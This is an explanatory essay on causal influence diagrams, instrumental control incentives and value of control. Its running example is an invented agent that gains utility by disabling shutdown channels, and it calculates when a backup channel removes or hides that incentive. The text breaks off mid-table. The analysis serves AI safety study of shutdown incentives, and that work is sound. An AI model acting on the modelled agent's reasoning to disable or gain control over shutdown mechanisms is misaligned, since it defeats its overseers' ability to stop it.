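# Graphical Control Incentives and the Value of Control When an Outcome Has Redundant Causes

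## What does a causal influence diagram say about an agent's incentives?

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem, with nodes for an agent's decisions, its goals and the relevant facts about its surroundings, and arrows for causal influence. Researchers in AI safety use these diagrams to work out which parts of its environment a system might have a reason to influence. A typical example is a content recommender rewarded for clicks. Its designers want it to match posts to the user's interests, not to shift the user's opinions to get more clicks. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, draws the problem as a graph in which the choice of posts influences opinions and opinions influence clicks, and identifies the risk from the path through opinions.

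An analyst who knows which variables influence which others, but not how strongly, can still test every variable in the graph for a control incentive. However, the test can flag a variable whose control would gain the agent nothing because another cause already guarantees the outcome. An outcome is overdetermined when two or more causes of it are present and each is sufficient without the others, as when two open switches each keep a lamp dark. In preemption, one cause produces the outcome and thereby prevents a second cause, which would otherwise have produced it, from acting. Redundant shutdown mechanisms raise this difficulty because any one of them is sufficient. The definitions are easiest to learn on a system with a single mechanism, where the graphical test and the calculated value of control still agree.

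### Models, interventions and policies

A CID is based on a structural causal model (SCM), a type of model that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. An SCM has endogenous variables, which the model explains, and exogenous variables, which stand for whatever the model leaves out. Each endogenous variable has a function that determines its value from its direct causes, called its parents, and from one exogenous variable of its own. All the randomness comes from the exogenous variables, so once their values are fixed, the functions determine everything else.

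An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. It affects variables downstream of X but not those upstream. A soft intervention instead gives X a new function of the same inputs, so X behaves differently without being fixed at one value.

A structural causal influence model (SCIM) is a structural causal model in which some variables are decisions and others are utilities. A decision variable has no function until the agent supplies one. Utility variables take real values, and the agent tries to maximise their expected sum. Carey credits the statistician Philip Dawid with first proposing SCIMs, in 2002, under the name "functional influence diagram". A causal influence diagram (CID) is the graph of a SCIM, without the functions and probabilities. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent observes before it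 chooses.

The agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns a decision to each possible observation. The rule may be randomized. Adding a policy to a SCIM turns it into an ordinary SCM, so Pearl's methods for analyzing interventions apply. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

Now take an agent that gains utility by staying on. The example is invented, and its numbers come from direct calculation, not from any published paper. The agent makes one decision, D, which is either to leave a shutdown channel alone or to disable it. The channel, C1, works unless the agent disables it. A stop, S, occurs if C1 works. Utility, U, is 1 if the agent stays on and 0 if it does not. The graph is a chain,

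D → C1 → S → U,

and with 1 for "works" or "occurs" the functions are

C1 = 0 if D = disable, and 1 if D = leave;
S = C1;
U = 1 − S.

Nothing here is random, and the agent observes nothing before it acts. A policy is therefore a probability p of disabling the channel C1. Expected utility equals p, so the only optimal policy is to disable C1 for certain.

The framework uses functions and exogenous variables because some of the definitions below refer to what a variable would have been in the same circumstances had the agent acted otherwise. Conditional probabilities would predict the results of any experiment, but they do not determine these counterfactuals. Suppose a channel works half the time whatever the agent does. A hidden coin, which is an exogenous variable, might determine whether the channel works regardless of the agent's action. Or the action might reverse the coin's effect, so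 that on every occasion the channel would have been in the opposite state had the agent acted differently. The two models have the same probabilities for each action, but their functions differ and imply opposite counterfactual outcomes on each occasion.

### Total effects and nested counterfactuals

The total effect of a decision is the change in the expected outcome when the action is switched and everything downstream is allowed to respond. For the shutdown example it is

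E[U | do(D = disable)] − E[U | do(D = leave)] = 1 − 0 = 1.

A total effect combines the decision's effects on the outcome along every causal path. To isolate the effect through one variable, C1, the framework uses a nested counterfactual, which sets C1 to the value it would have under some possible decision d. C1(d) denotes that value, and U[C1(d)] denotes the utility that results when C1 takes that value and the agent's actual decision stays the same.

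The agent's actual decision is to disable C1. We first find the value C1 would have had if the agent had left it alone, which is C1(leave) = 1, a working channel. We then keep the decision at disable, set C1 to 1, and compute S and U. The stop occurs and utility is 0.

| Situation | D | C1 | S | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves the channel alone | leave | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent disables the channel | disable | 0 | 0 | 1 |
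| Agent disables, but C1 is as it would be under "leave" | disable | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the agent disables a channel that keeps working, which no experimenter could bring about by choosing an action. The row is useful because it differs from the row above only in the decision's influence on C1.

### The instrumental control incentive

Tom Everitt and co-authors introduced the instrumental control incentive (ICI) in *Agent Incentives* (2021), as a way to establish whether an agent can influence its utility by way of a given variable. A model with one decision has an ICI on a variable X if, for every optimal policy π,

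E[ U[X(d)] | π ] ≠ E[ U | π ],

where both expectations are conditional on whatever the agent has observed. On the right is the utility the agent expects under its optimal policy. On the left is what it would expect if X alone behaved as though the decision had been d. The formula leaves d open, but in a problem with two actions there is only one alternative to the action the agent takes.

For C1, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 1. There is only one optimal policy to check, so C1 has an ICI. S also has an ICI by the same steps, because forcing S to take the value it would have under "leave" lowers utility to 0.

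The relevant quantity is what Pearl calls a natural indirect effect, the part of a decision's effect that passes through a chosen intermediate variable. In a simple chain, the whole effect passes through C1, so the indirect effect through C1 equals the total effect. In a graph with several routes, the two can differ.

*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, offers a more concrete reading, in which the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy influences the world only through the variable, and the other influences it in every other way. If the copy that acts through the variable makes a difference to utility, the variable has an ICI. In the shutdown example, the decision acts only through C1, so the other copy has no effect. The agent stays on if the C1 copy is set to "disable" and stops if it is set to "leave". Using two copies makes it possible to tell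 whether an agent has a use for influence it already has. Giving the agent complete control of the variable would not show this, because complete control may include powers the agent's real decision never had.

An ICI on a variable means that the agent's influence on it affects utility, but not whether that influence raises or lowers utility. Suppose that disabling C1 also turns on a warning light that nobody looks at. Every optimal policy turns the light on, but the light has no ICI because utility would be the same with it off. Carey states that an ICI excludes such side effects, even when all optimal policies share them. Now suppose instead that disabling C1 triggers a fine, F, which reduces utility by 0.2. Disabling is still optimal, with a utility of 0.8 compared with 0 for leaving C1 alone. If F alone took the value it would have under "leave", utility would rise to 1. The definition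 requires only a difference in utility, so F has an ICI even though the agent would much prefer not to trigger it.

### Value of control

An older concept, which decision analysts developed well before its use in AI safety, concerns influence the agent may not have. The value of control of X is the rise in the best attainable expected utility if the agent could also choose how X behaves, at no cost. As a formula,

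max over π and g of E[ U | π, g ] − max over π of E[ U | π ],

where g is a soft intervention on X, that is, any new function from X's existing inputs to its values. The agent picks its policy and the new function together. The difference can never be negative, since the agent is free to choose the function X already has.

Value of control and an ICI both start from the best the agent can do now, but value of control considers adding a power, while an ICI considers undoing one piece of the agent's influence. An agent can therefore have either without the other. In an example from Everitt and colleagues' essay, Mr Jones decides whether to water his lawn. He would gain from controlling the weather, but his sprinkler has no effect on it, so the weather has value of control and no ICI. In the shutdown example, C1 has an ICI but no value of control, because the agent already gets everything it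 can want by disabling C1 and would gain nothing from more power over it.

### The two path tests

Both concepts have a test that uses only the graph. A CID with one decision D admits an ICI on X if and only if a directed path (one that follows the arrows) runs from D to a utility node and includes X. X may be the last node on the path, so every utility node downstream of D meets this condition. In the chain D → C1 → S → U, the nodes C1, S and U all meet it.

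A CID with one decision admits positive value of control on X if and only if a directed path runs from X to a utility node after the analyst deletes the arrows from useless observations to the decision. An observation is useless, or "nonrequisite", if the agent can learn nothing relevant from it beyond what its other observations already provide. The test does not require a path from the decision to X.

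An exact graphical rule also identifies nonrequisite observations. For any observation, the given nodes are the decision and the agent's other observations. The observation is nonrequisite if every path between it and the utility nodes downstream of the decision is blocked, where paths can follow arrows in either direction. A path is blocked if it passes through a given node where its arrows run straight through or both point away. It is also blocked if two of its arrowheads meet at a node and neither that node nor anything downstream of it is given.

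*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the deletion with a system that recommends a calorie intake to make its user fitter. The system sees a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance that another program computes from the step count alone. The estimate adds no information to the step count, so its arrow to the decision is deleted. This removes the only path from the estimate to fitness, so controlling the estimate has no value in any model with this graph. The arrow from the step count stays, so the tracker's firmware passes the test, because a path runs from it through the step count and the recommendation to fitness. The system would gain from better firmware because it would get better information. Neither the firmware nor the step count could have an ICI, because the recommendation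 influences neither.

The deletion makes no difference for variables downstream of the decision. The graph has no loops, so a path from such a variable to utility cannot go back through D and contains no observation arrow to delete. Every variable that passes the test for an ICI therefore also passes the test for value of control. In a model with specific numbers, however, a variable can have an ICI without having value of control, as C1 does in the one-channel example.

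A graph admits an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it, where a model fills in the graph's functions and probabilities. If a variable fails the path test, no choice of functions will produce the incentive, so the analyst can rule it out. If the variable passes, some choice of functions would produce the incentive, but a particular model may still lack it.

A model can lack an ICI that its graph admits. For example, suppose the shutdown channel, C1, has three strengths (full, half and off), the agent can only reduce it from full to half, and the stop occurs unless the channel is off. The graph is the same chain as before, and each arrow is genuine because the action affects the channel's strength, the strength affects the stop, and the stop affects utility. But the stop occurs whatever the agent does, so its utility is 0 under either action, and remains 0 if C1 behaves as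 it would have under the other action. The model therefore has no ICI on C1. Carey acknowledges that the tests are conclusive only when they rule an incentive out, and that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it.

### From "intervention incentive" to ICI

The 2019 report by Everitt and colleagues had a single concept where there are now two. It defined an "intervention incentive" on X as present when the agent's maximum expected utility strictly increases if it can also choose a soft intervention on X. This is the same as positive value of control, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledged. Their contribution was the path test. According to Carey, earlier work had established only that a variable must be an ancestor of a utility node to have positive value of control, and had not accounted for useless observations.

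The concept of an intervention incentive was too broad to be a good guide to what an agent might do, because an agent can have an intervention incentive on things it cannot influence. Everitt and colleagues gave the example of wishing that gravity were weaker. If a variable X lay downstream of a decision, they took an intervention incentive on X as a sign that the agent might control X as an instrumental goal. Otherwise, they considered the incentive relevant mainly where the model was only an approximation and the agent might find an influence its designers had overlooked.

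An intervention incentive can exist even when the system has no means to act on the variable, as one of Everitt and colleagues' applications shows. A question-answering system that earns reward for correct answers has a reason to influence the world so that its answers come true. A proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle, tosses a coin for each question to decide whether people read the answer. If they read it, the reward is zero regardless. If nobody reads it, the reward depends on whether the answer was right. In the unread case the state of the world still affects the reward, so the intervention incentive on it remains, and Everitt and colleagues had to add separately that the system could no longer act on it. The ICI test checks for both a path from the answer to the world and a path from the world to the reward. The second path is missing when people read the answer and the first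 is missing when they don't, so there is no ICI on the state of the world in either case.

*Agent Incentives* made that combination of motive and means a separate concept, the instrumental control incentive (ICI), and went back to calling the older idea value of control. The 2019 definitions needed only conditional probabilities, but the ICI uses a nested counterfactual, which requires functions, so the paper introduced the structural causal influence model (SCIM).

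Carey's thesis contains a longer version of the 2021 paper, under the title *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*. It defines an ICI by the same inequality but applies it to sets of variables. The counterfactual simultaneously gives every variable in the set the value it would have under d. The graph passes the test if a path from the decision to utility goes through at least one of these variables. For a set with one variable, the definition is the same as in the 2021 paper. Carey also states separately which variables each decision can observe, and moves value of control to an appendix.

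The longer version adds the impact incentive, which is present when every optimal policy makes a variable differ from its value under a baseline policy by more than some threshold. Its graphical test requires only that the variable and some utility node both lie downstream of the decision, with no path from one to the other. The unwatched warning light has no ICI, but it does have an impact incentive relative to a policy of leaving the channel alone.

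## What do the measures say when another cause already guarantees the outcome?

Suppose the agent's designers add a backup shutdown channel, C2, that the agent's decision cannot affect. The agent now stops if either channel works. In the basic version of the example, C2 never fails. Like the one-channel version, this example is invented, and its numbers are calculated directly from the definitions.

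The graph keeps the chain D → C1 → S → U and gains one arrow, C2 → S. The functions are

C1 = 0 if D = disable, and 1 if D = leave;
S = 1 if C1 = 1 or C2 = 1, and 0 otherwise;
U = 1 − S.

C2 has no parents. Setting it to 1 models a backup that works, and 0 models one that doesn't. There are four combinations of the agent's action and the backup's state.

| C2 | D | C1 | S | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
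| dead (0) | leave | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| dead (0) | disable | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| working (1) | leave | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| working (1) | disable | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two rows with a dead backup reproduce the one-channel example, in which disabling C1 raises utility from 0 to 1. With a working backup, the stop occurs under both actions, and the total effect of disabling C1 is

E[U | do(D = disable)] − E[U | do(D = leave)] = 0 − 0 = 0.

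The agent stays on only if neither channel works, so U = (1 − C1)(1 − C2) in both cases. Disabling C1 raises the first factor from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1 − C2.

When C2 works, the agent's action has zero total effect because the stop occurs on every occasion whatever the agent does. A total effect can also be zero because opposite effects cancel, as when an action helps the agent on half of all occasions and hurts it equally on the other half. *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (Shachter and Heckerman, 2010) calls a variable "unresponsive" to a decision if, in every possible state of the world, its value is the same whichever option the decision-maker takes. This is a stronger condition than a zero total effect, and S meets it when C2 works. S is therefore an exception to the paper's rule of thumb that variables downstream of a decision respond to it.

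The stop is overdetermined only if the agent leaves C1 alone, because both channels then work and either would be enough to cause it. If the agent disables C1, the backup causes the stop by itself.

### One graph, two sets of results

The two models have the same graph, so they have the same graphical properties, but they differ in the quantities that depend on their functions and probabilities.

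| | C2 dead | C2 working |
|---|---|---|
| Graph admits an ICI on | C1, S, U | C1, S, U |
| Graph admits value of control on | C1, C2, S, U | C1, C2, S, U |
| Best attainable expected utility | 1 | 0 |
| Total effect of disabling C1 | 1 | 0 |
| Variables that have an ICI | C1, S, U | none |
| Value of control of C1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of control of C2 | 0 | 1 |
| Value of control of S | 0 | 1 |

With C2 dead, the model behaves like the one-channel example, so C1, S and U all have an ICI.

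With C2 working, every policy yields 0, so every policy is optimal, including those that choose at random. An ICI on C1 would require a difference in expected utility under all of them. But if C1 took the value it would have had under the other action, C2 would still stop the agent and utility would still be 0 under any of these policies, so the two sides of the definition are equal. S would be 1 under either action, so giving it its value under the other action also changes nothing. Therefore, neither C1 nor S has an ICI, although the graph admits one on both.

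*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives an earlier version of the definition. It explicitly requires that, for each optimal policy, the two expected utilities differ for some observation with positive probability and some alternative decision. Here the agent observes nothing and has only two actions, so there are few cases to check, and with C2 working the two expected utilities are equal in all of them.

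The agent may still disable C1 even though there is no ICI on it. Disabling C1 and leaving it alone are both optimal, and the model gives no basis for predicting which the agent will choose. There is also no impact incentive on C1 relative to a policy of leaving it alone, because that baseline policy is itself optimal. When C2 is inactive, there is an impact incentive, because the only optimal policy puts C1 in a different state from the baseline.

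C2 shows the opposite pattern from C1. No arrow leads from D to C2, so no model with this graph has an ICI on C2. But when C2 works, its value of control is 1, because an agent that controlled C2 could switch it off, disable C1 with its ordinary decision, and stay on. If the agent had been leaving C1 alone, which is optimal without control of C2, it would gain nothing from switching off C2 unless it also changed its decision. The definition allows for this by letting the agent choose its policy and C2's new function together.

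Control of S is also worth 1 and needs no such coordination, because the agent could prevent the stop whatever the channels did. Control of C1 is worth 0, since C2 would still produce the stop no matter what function the agent gave C1.

### Value of control as a price

Value of control comes from decision analysis, where practitioners used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* instead uses the diagrams to predict what a trained system will do. It credits value of control to Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986), which gave an algorithm for finding the optimal policy directly from a diagram, without first converting it into a decision tree. An analyst could then alter the diagram and evaluate it again, and value of control compares the results before and after such a change.

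Shachter and Heckerman define value of control as the most a decision-maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control the distribution of a variable optimally. They cite a 1990 chapter by the decision analyst James Matheson for the idea. Value of control is a counterpart to the value of clairvoyance, the most one should pay to observe a variable before deciding. The price equals the difference in value between two diagrams because they assume the decision-maker maximizes either total value or an exponential utility of it. In the shutdown example, when C2 is working, the agent should pay up to 1 to control either C2 or S, and nothing to control C1.

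Choosing how a variable behaves gives more control than fixing it at one value, and Shachter and Heckerman value the two separately. In their example, a firm sees a forecast of demand before it decides how much stock to hold. A wizard who fixed the forecast at "highest demand" would not help the firm, because the forecast would no longer carry any information about demand. A wizard who made the forecast track demand more closely could be worth as much as knowing demand in advance. The two values are equal if a variable has no parents, or if conditioning on the variable separates its parents from utility. C1, C2 and S each meet one of these conditions, so it was enough above to consider switching each of them on or off.

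The value of control is calculated on the assumption that the wizard intervenes on the chosen variable alone, so that any other effects follow from the change in that variable. To show what can go wrong, Shachter and Heckerman cite a horror story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes on a monkey's paw for wealth and receives it through the death of his son. In the shutdown example, if the wizard's method of silencing C2 also alerted an operator, who then cut the power, the intervention would be worth nothing to the agent.

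Wizards may also be unreliable. Matheson and Matheson (2005), in *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, corrected the earlier method of calculating value of control and added a measure of an intervention's quality that runs from 0 to 1. They were concerned that perfect control might be worth a great deal and slightly imperfect control very little, so that an analyst who valued only perfect control would give bad advice. The value doesn't drop sharply like this in the two-channel example. A wizard who silences C2 with probability 0.9 is worth 0.9, since the agent can disable C1 and stay on nine times out of ten.

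A high value of control over a variable is useful advice for a human client who can't currently control it, because the client can look for a way to do so. It is less useful for predicting behavior, since the agent in the example has no way to control C2.

That assumes the model correctly represents what the agent can influence. Everitt and colleagues mention a possibility that a modeler could easily have missed, which is that someone showed the right sequence of moves in a *Super Mario* game can make it run arbitrary code. If a model wrongly omitted an arrow from D to C2, the value of control of C2 would indicate how much the agent stood to gain through that route.

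### Two reasons for a zero

C1 has a value of control of 0 in both columns of the table, but for different reasons, which can't be told apart from the zeros alone. When C2 is dead, as in the one-channel example, the agent already has all the control it needs through D, whereas no state of C1 would help when C2 is working.

To separate the two, consider taking control away. Suppose someone fixes C1 in its working state so that the agent's decision no longer affects it. The loss from losing control is

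max over π of E[ U | π ] − max over π of E[ U | π, do(C1 = 1) ].

The formula gives 1 − 0 = 1 when C2 is dead and 0 − 0 = 0 when C2 is working. It measures how much utility the agent loses when it can no longer control the variable. Carey and colleagues give a similar informal explanation of their definition, saying that if the decision influences utility through a variable, the agent can benefit from controlling that variable or lose utility from losing control of it.

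The following table gives the best attainable expected utility with C1 fixed in its working state, with C1 under the influence the agent actually has, and with C1 under complete control. The loss is the difference between the first two values, and the value of control is the difference between the last two. The table also includes a case in which the agent's attempt to disable C1 succeeds only 60% of the time.

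| Model | C1 fixed as working | Influence through D | Complete control of C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2 dead | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C2 dead, disabling works 60% of the time | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| C2 working | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the first and second columns is the loss from losing control, and the difference between the second and third is the value of control. When the backup, C2, is dead and the action is fully effective, the loss is 1 and the value of control is 0, so the agent would gain nothing from more control of C1 but would lose 1 if an engineer made C1 tamper-proof. With the less effective action, the loss is 0.6 and the value of control is 0.4. When C2 is working, both measures are 0, so the agent has no incentive to gain control of C1 or to keep it.

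The question has to include the state in which the variable is fixed. With C2 dead, fixing C1 in its disabled state would not make the agent worse off, because the agent would disable it anyway. For a shutdown channel, the working state is the natural choice because the designers want to preserve it.

An ICI also concerns removing the agent's influence on a variable. In the two-channel example, an ICI is present exactly when the loss is positive, but this equivalence can fail in more complicated models for two reasons.

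First, the loss can be negative. The fine of 0.2 in the earlier example has an ICI, but fixing it at zero would raise the agent's best result from 0.8 to 1, a loss of −0.2.

The second is that the formula lets the agent change its plan. Suppose C2 is dead and the agent has a third action, which jams the stop mechanism directly but reduces its utility by 0.1. Disabling C1 carries no such penalty and remains optimal. The definition of an ICI holds the agent's action fixed at disabling C1 even though C1 goes on working, so it compares a utility of 1 with a utility of 0. If C1 were stuck in its working state, the agent would jam the mechanism instead and obtain 0.9. Losing control of C1 would therefore reduce its utility by only 0.1.

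A variable can have an ICI without having positive value of control, though the two are easily confused. An appendix to Carey's thesis describes a model in which the decision D is 0 or 1, a variable W copies D, and utility is W + D. Carey states that W has both an ICI and positive value of control. W does have an ICI, because the optimal decision is D = 1, which gives a utility of 2, and giving W the value it would have under D = 0 lowers the utility to 1. Whether W has positive value of control depends on which values it can take, which the example does not specify. If W can exceed 1, the agent would gain from setting it higher. If W can only be 0 or 1, the agent already has it at the maximum, so the value of control is 0. Like C1 with a dead backup, W then has no value of control, but fixing it at 0 lowers utility by 1.

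### Guaranteed bad and guaranteed good outcomes

The working backup guarantees an outcome that is bad for the agent. Replacing the two shutdown channels with two power supplies makes the guaranteed outcome good instead. The agent decides whether to connect the first supply, P1. The second, P2, always works, and the agent cannot affect it. The agent stays on if either supply works, and its utility is again 1 for staying on and 0 otherwise.

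The graph has the same shape as before. The total effect of connecting P1 is 1 − 1 = 0, all policies are optimal, and no variable has an ICI, so these measures don't distinguish this model from the one with a working shutdown backup. But in this model no variable has value of control, because utility is already at its maximum. Even complete control of P1, P2 or whether it stays on would not let the agent do better.

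A variable's value of control is at most the highest utility the model allows minus the highest expected utility the agent can already achieve. This limit is zero when the best outcome is guaranteed and largest when the worst outcome is guaranteed. If the highest possible utility is 1 and the guaranteed outcome is worth 0.7, control of a variable is worth at most 0.3.

The agent with two power supplies does not need P2 in particular. If someone held P2 in a failed state, the agent would connect P1 and stay on, so the loss would be 0. Holding both supplies in a failed state would cause a loss of 1.

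A total effect of zero therefore does not distinguish the agent that gets what it wants whatever it does from the agent that cannot get what it wants through any available action. The table shows the second agent's unmet need as a value of control of 1 on C2 and S.

### The dependence that the backup hides

With C2 working, disabling C1 does nothing, but the reason lies in the state of C2, and an intervention can change that state. Holding C2 dead while switching the agent's action gives

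E[U | do(D = disable, C2 = 0)] − E[U | do(D = leave, C2 = 0)] = 1 − 0 = 1.

The outcome depends on the agent's action, but this dependence appears only if the backup is removed. Neither the total effect nor the ICI detects it, because both leave C2 at its actual value. The path test still flags C1, partly because it ignores the actual value of C2.

The latent effect distinguishes disabling C1 from an action that is irrelevant to the outcome. Suppose the agent could separately switch on the unwatched warning light. Doing so would have zero total effect whether C2 was working or held dead. That would remain true under any change to the channels, whereas disabling C1 has zero total effect only while C2 works. If C2 might fail, the total effect of disabling C1 includes some of the latent effect. If there were more channels, an analyst would have to hold every channel except C1 dead to find it.

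The latent effect also explains why control of C2 is worth 1. Removing this backup keeps the agent on only because the agent already has power over C1. If the designers made C1 tamper-proof, so that D no longer affected it, control of C2 would be worth 0, because C1 would stop the agent however C2 behaved.

A backup behaves differently when the agent's own action activates it. Suppose the agent's command to disable C1 trips an alarm that activates C2, which otherwise stays dormant. The total effect of disabling C1 is again 0, but now the action replaces one sufficient cause of the stop with another, so the two are never present together. An arrow runs from D to C2, so the graph admits an ICI on C2. Complete control of C1 would now be worth 1, because the agent could choose "leave", which keeps C2 dormant, and use its new power to switch C1 off without tripping the alarm.

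## Why does the graph flag an incentive that the numbers do not show?

When the backup, C2, always works, C1 has no ICI even though it lies on a path from the agent's decision to its utility. This is consistent with the path test, because a flag means only that the incentive exists in some model with that graph. The proofs behind the test show where the backup's state stops affecting the result.

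### The two halves of the theorem

*Agent Incentives* gives a soundness proof for variables that fail the ICI test and a separate completeness proof for variables that pass it.

The soundness proof assumes that the graph has no directed path from D to X or none from X to utility. If no path leads from D to X, then for any fixed values of the exogenous variables, X takes the same value under every decision, because a variable other than D can change only if one of its parents changes, and D is not an ancestor of X. Giving X the value it would have had under another decision therefore changes nothing, and U[X(d)] = U. If no path leads from X to utility, X may vary with the decision, but utility does not depend on X, so again U[X(d)] = U.

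The equality holds for each setting of the exogenous variables, so it also holds on average, whatever their probabilities. It holds under every policy, which is more than the definition of an ICI requires. Changing the reliability of the channels, or how much the agent loses by stopping, therefore could not create an ICI on C2 or on the unwatched warning light.

The completeness proof builds a model around one directed path from D through X to a utility node U. Every variable on the path is 0 or 1, and each one after D copies the one before it. Every variable off the path is 0. Utility then equals D, so the only optimal policy is D = 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X took the value it would have had under D = 0, the variables after it would copy that 0, and utility would be 0. The two expected utilities differ, so X has an ICI.

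For C1 in the two-channel graph, this recipe gives

C1 = D;
S = C1;
U = S;
C2 = 0.

The last line switches the backup off. S also does not depend on C2, which the framework allows because a function need not use all of its inputs. The recipe reverses the agent's goal, since U = S rewards the agent for stopping.

The dead-backup model from the previous section also has an ICI on C1, and it keeps the original goal and the rule that either channel is enough. An analyst who objects that the model above is no longer the shutdown problem can use this one instead. When C2 is 0, "C1 or C2" is just C1, so the stop copies C1 as the proof requires. Only the state of the backup has to change to produce the incentive, and the graph does not record that state.

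The models with a working and a dead backup have identical graphs, so no graphical test can flag C1 in one and not the other. A test that flagged C1 in neither would miss the incentive to control it when the backup is dead.

### What an arrow leaves out

Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, give the usual rule for drawing a causal diagram, which is to add an arrow from one variable to another if the first is an input to the second's function. They stress that an arrow means the second variable may depend on the first, and that the diagram's assumptions lie in its missing arrows. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes a diagram as "non-committal regarding the form of the mechanisms".

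In the shutdown graph, C1 and C2 each have an arrow into S. The same arrows could represent a stop that either channel can cause alone, a stop that needs both, or a partial stop in which each channel cuts half of the agent's power. The table shows how much utility the agent gains by disabling C1 under each rule, with U = 1 − S.

| Rule for the stop | S | Gain if C2 is dead | Gain if C2 works |
|---|---|---|---|
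| Either channel is enough | C1 or C2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both channels are needed | C1 and C2 | 0 | 1 |
| Each channel cuts half the power | (C1 + C2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All six models have the same graph. C1 has an ICI in the four where the gain is not zero, because C1 is the agent's only route to S. Under the "and" rule, the backup has the opposite effect from before, and the agent has a reason to disable C1 only when C2 works. An analyst who knows only that a second channel feeds into the stop cannot tell whether it protects the first.

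When the backup always works, deleting the arrow from C1 to S gives a simpler model, S = C2, which matches the original under every policy the agent could adopt but can differ from it when someone intervenes on C2. If an engineer takes C2 offline for repair while C1 is working, the original model correctly predicts that the agent will still stop, but the reduced model predicts that it will stay on. The path test on the reduced graph would also not flag an incentive to control C1, even though the agent would gain 1 by disabling C1 during the repair.

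In a related example, an appendix to *Agent Incentives* compares two diagrams that differ only in the direction of one arrow and give the same joint distribution under every policy. Only the diagram with the correct direction shows that the upstream variable can have positive value of control. So a graph for incentive analysis has to represent correctly the effects of interventions that the agent's own decision would never bring about.

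### How rare is an exact zero?

One defence of the path test is that its exceptions are very unusual. Disabling C1 has no effect only if C2 works with a probability of exactly 1. Researchers who infer causal graphs from data rely on a similar idea called faithfulness. A probability distribution is faithful to a graph if its variables are independent only where the graph implies it by the rule for blocked paths. The same rule identifies useless observations.

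*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) lists three ways faithfulness can fail. Two paths may cancel, as when opening a window makes a thermostat turn up the heating and the extra heat exactly offsets the cold air. A variable may be constant, or one variable may be an exact copy of another. The shutdown example with a working backup has constant variables, because C2 is always 1 and the "or" rule therefore makes S constant too.

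The classic argument that such cases are negligible concerns volume in the space of possible parameters. Let q be the probability that C2 works, and let s(i, j) be the probability of a stop when C1 has the value i and C2 has the value j. The effect of C1 on the probability of a stop is then

(1 − q)[s(1,0) − s(0,0)] + q[s(1,1) − s(0,1)].

This is zero only when five numbers satisfy one equation. The solutions form a surface with no volume in the five-dimensional space, just as a line has no area. The working backup lies on that surface, since q = 1 and s(1,1) = s(0,1) = 1.

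Meek (1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, proved the general result for variables with finitely many values. An independence that the graph does not imply holds only if the parameters satisfy a certain polynomial equation. Some parameter values violate that equation, so its solutions have zero volume. A graph has only finitely many possible independences, so the solutions for all of them together still have zero volume. A model whose parameters are drawn at random from a smooth distribution is therefore unfaithful with probability zero.

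Boeken and colleagues extend the conclusion to networks whose probabilities need not follow any particular formula, using closeness between distributions instead of volume. They prove that a faithful distribution stays faithful under any small enough change, and that an arbitrarily small change can make an unfaithful one faithful.

These theorems are about statistical independence, so they do not by themselves establish how often an incentive is present. In the two-channel graph, getting from dependence to an incentive is easy. If disabling C1 has any effect on the stop, one action is strictly better than the other, and C1 has an ICI because the whole effect passes through it. For graphs in general, how often incentives are present remains an open question, as Carey acknowledged.

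The model in the completeness proof is itself unfaithful, since it consists entirely of constants and copies. If zero volume were a sufficient reason to ignore a model, an analyst would also have to ignore the model that justifies the flag. The defence still holds because small changes affect the two models differently. If each copying step failed once in a thousand times, the agent would still clearly prefer D = 1 and the ICI would remain, whereas if the backup failed as often, the value of control would no longer be exactly zero.

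But engineers don't choose the reliability of a shutdown system at random. They install a backup to bring q close to 1, so real systems cluster around the parameter values that the volume argument treats as negligible. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, gives a general reason to distrust faithfulness in designed systems. A control system exists to hold some variable constant against disturbances, so it can show correlations indistinguishable from zero between strongly connected variables, and this pattern persists when its parameters vary.

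The comparison between redundancy and control is limited because a thermostat responds to a larger disturbance with a larger correction, whereas a backup that works with probability q leaves an effect of 1 − q for the agent to exploit. Ordinary redundancy therefore tends to make the effect small but not exactly zero.

Small effects are also common under the defence's own assumption of random parameters. Suppose q is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. By direct calculation, the effect 1 − q is exactly zero with probability 0 and smaller than 0.05 with probability 0.05. Now let the agent's attempt to disable C1 succeed with probability a, and let the stop mechanism respond to C1 with probability r. The effect becomes

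a × r × (1 − q).

| Quantities drawn at random | Chance of an exact zero | Chance of an effect below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0 | 5% |
| q and a | 0 | 20% |
| q, a and r | 0 | 42% |

Each quantity that is drawn is independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the rest equal 1. Each imperfect link shrinks the effect because the probabilities multiply.

Meek saw a similar problem in learning graphs from data, and suggested that the interesting difficulties there concern near violations of faithfulness. The problem is greater for incentives, because the definition of an ICI requires only that two expected utilities differ, whether by 0.0001 or by 1. The faithfulness argument can make it likely that a flagged incentive is present, but it gives no reason to expect the incentive to be worth much.

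### Drawing the graph for one context

An analyst who knows the functions can record some of what the ordinary graph omits. With the "or" rule, S depends on C1 when C2 is 0 and ignores C1 when C2 is 1. This is context-specific independence, meaning that two variables are independent given one value of a third variable but not given another. The analyst can draw a separate graph for each value:

| Context | Rule for S | Graph |
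|---|---|---|
| C2 = 0 | S = C1 | D → C1 → S → U |
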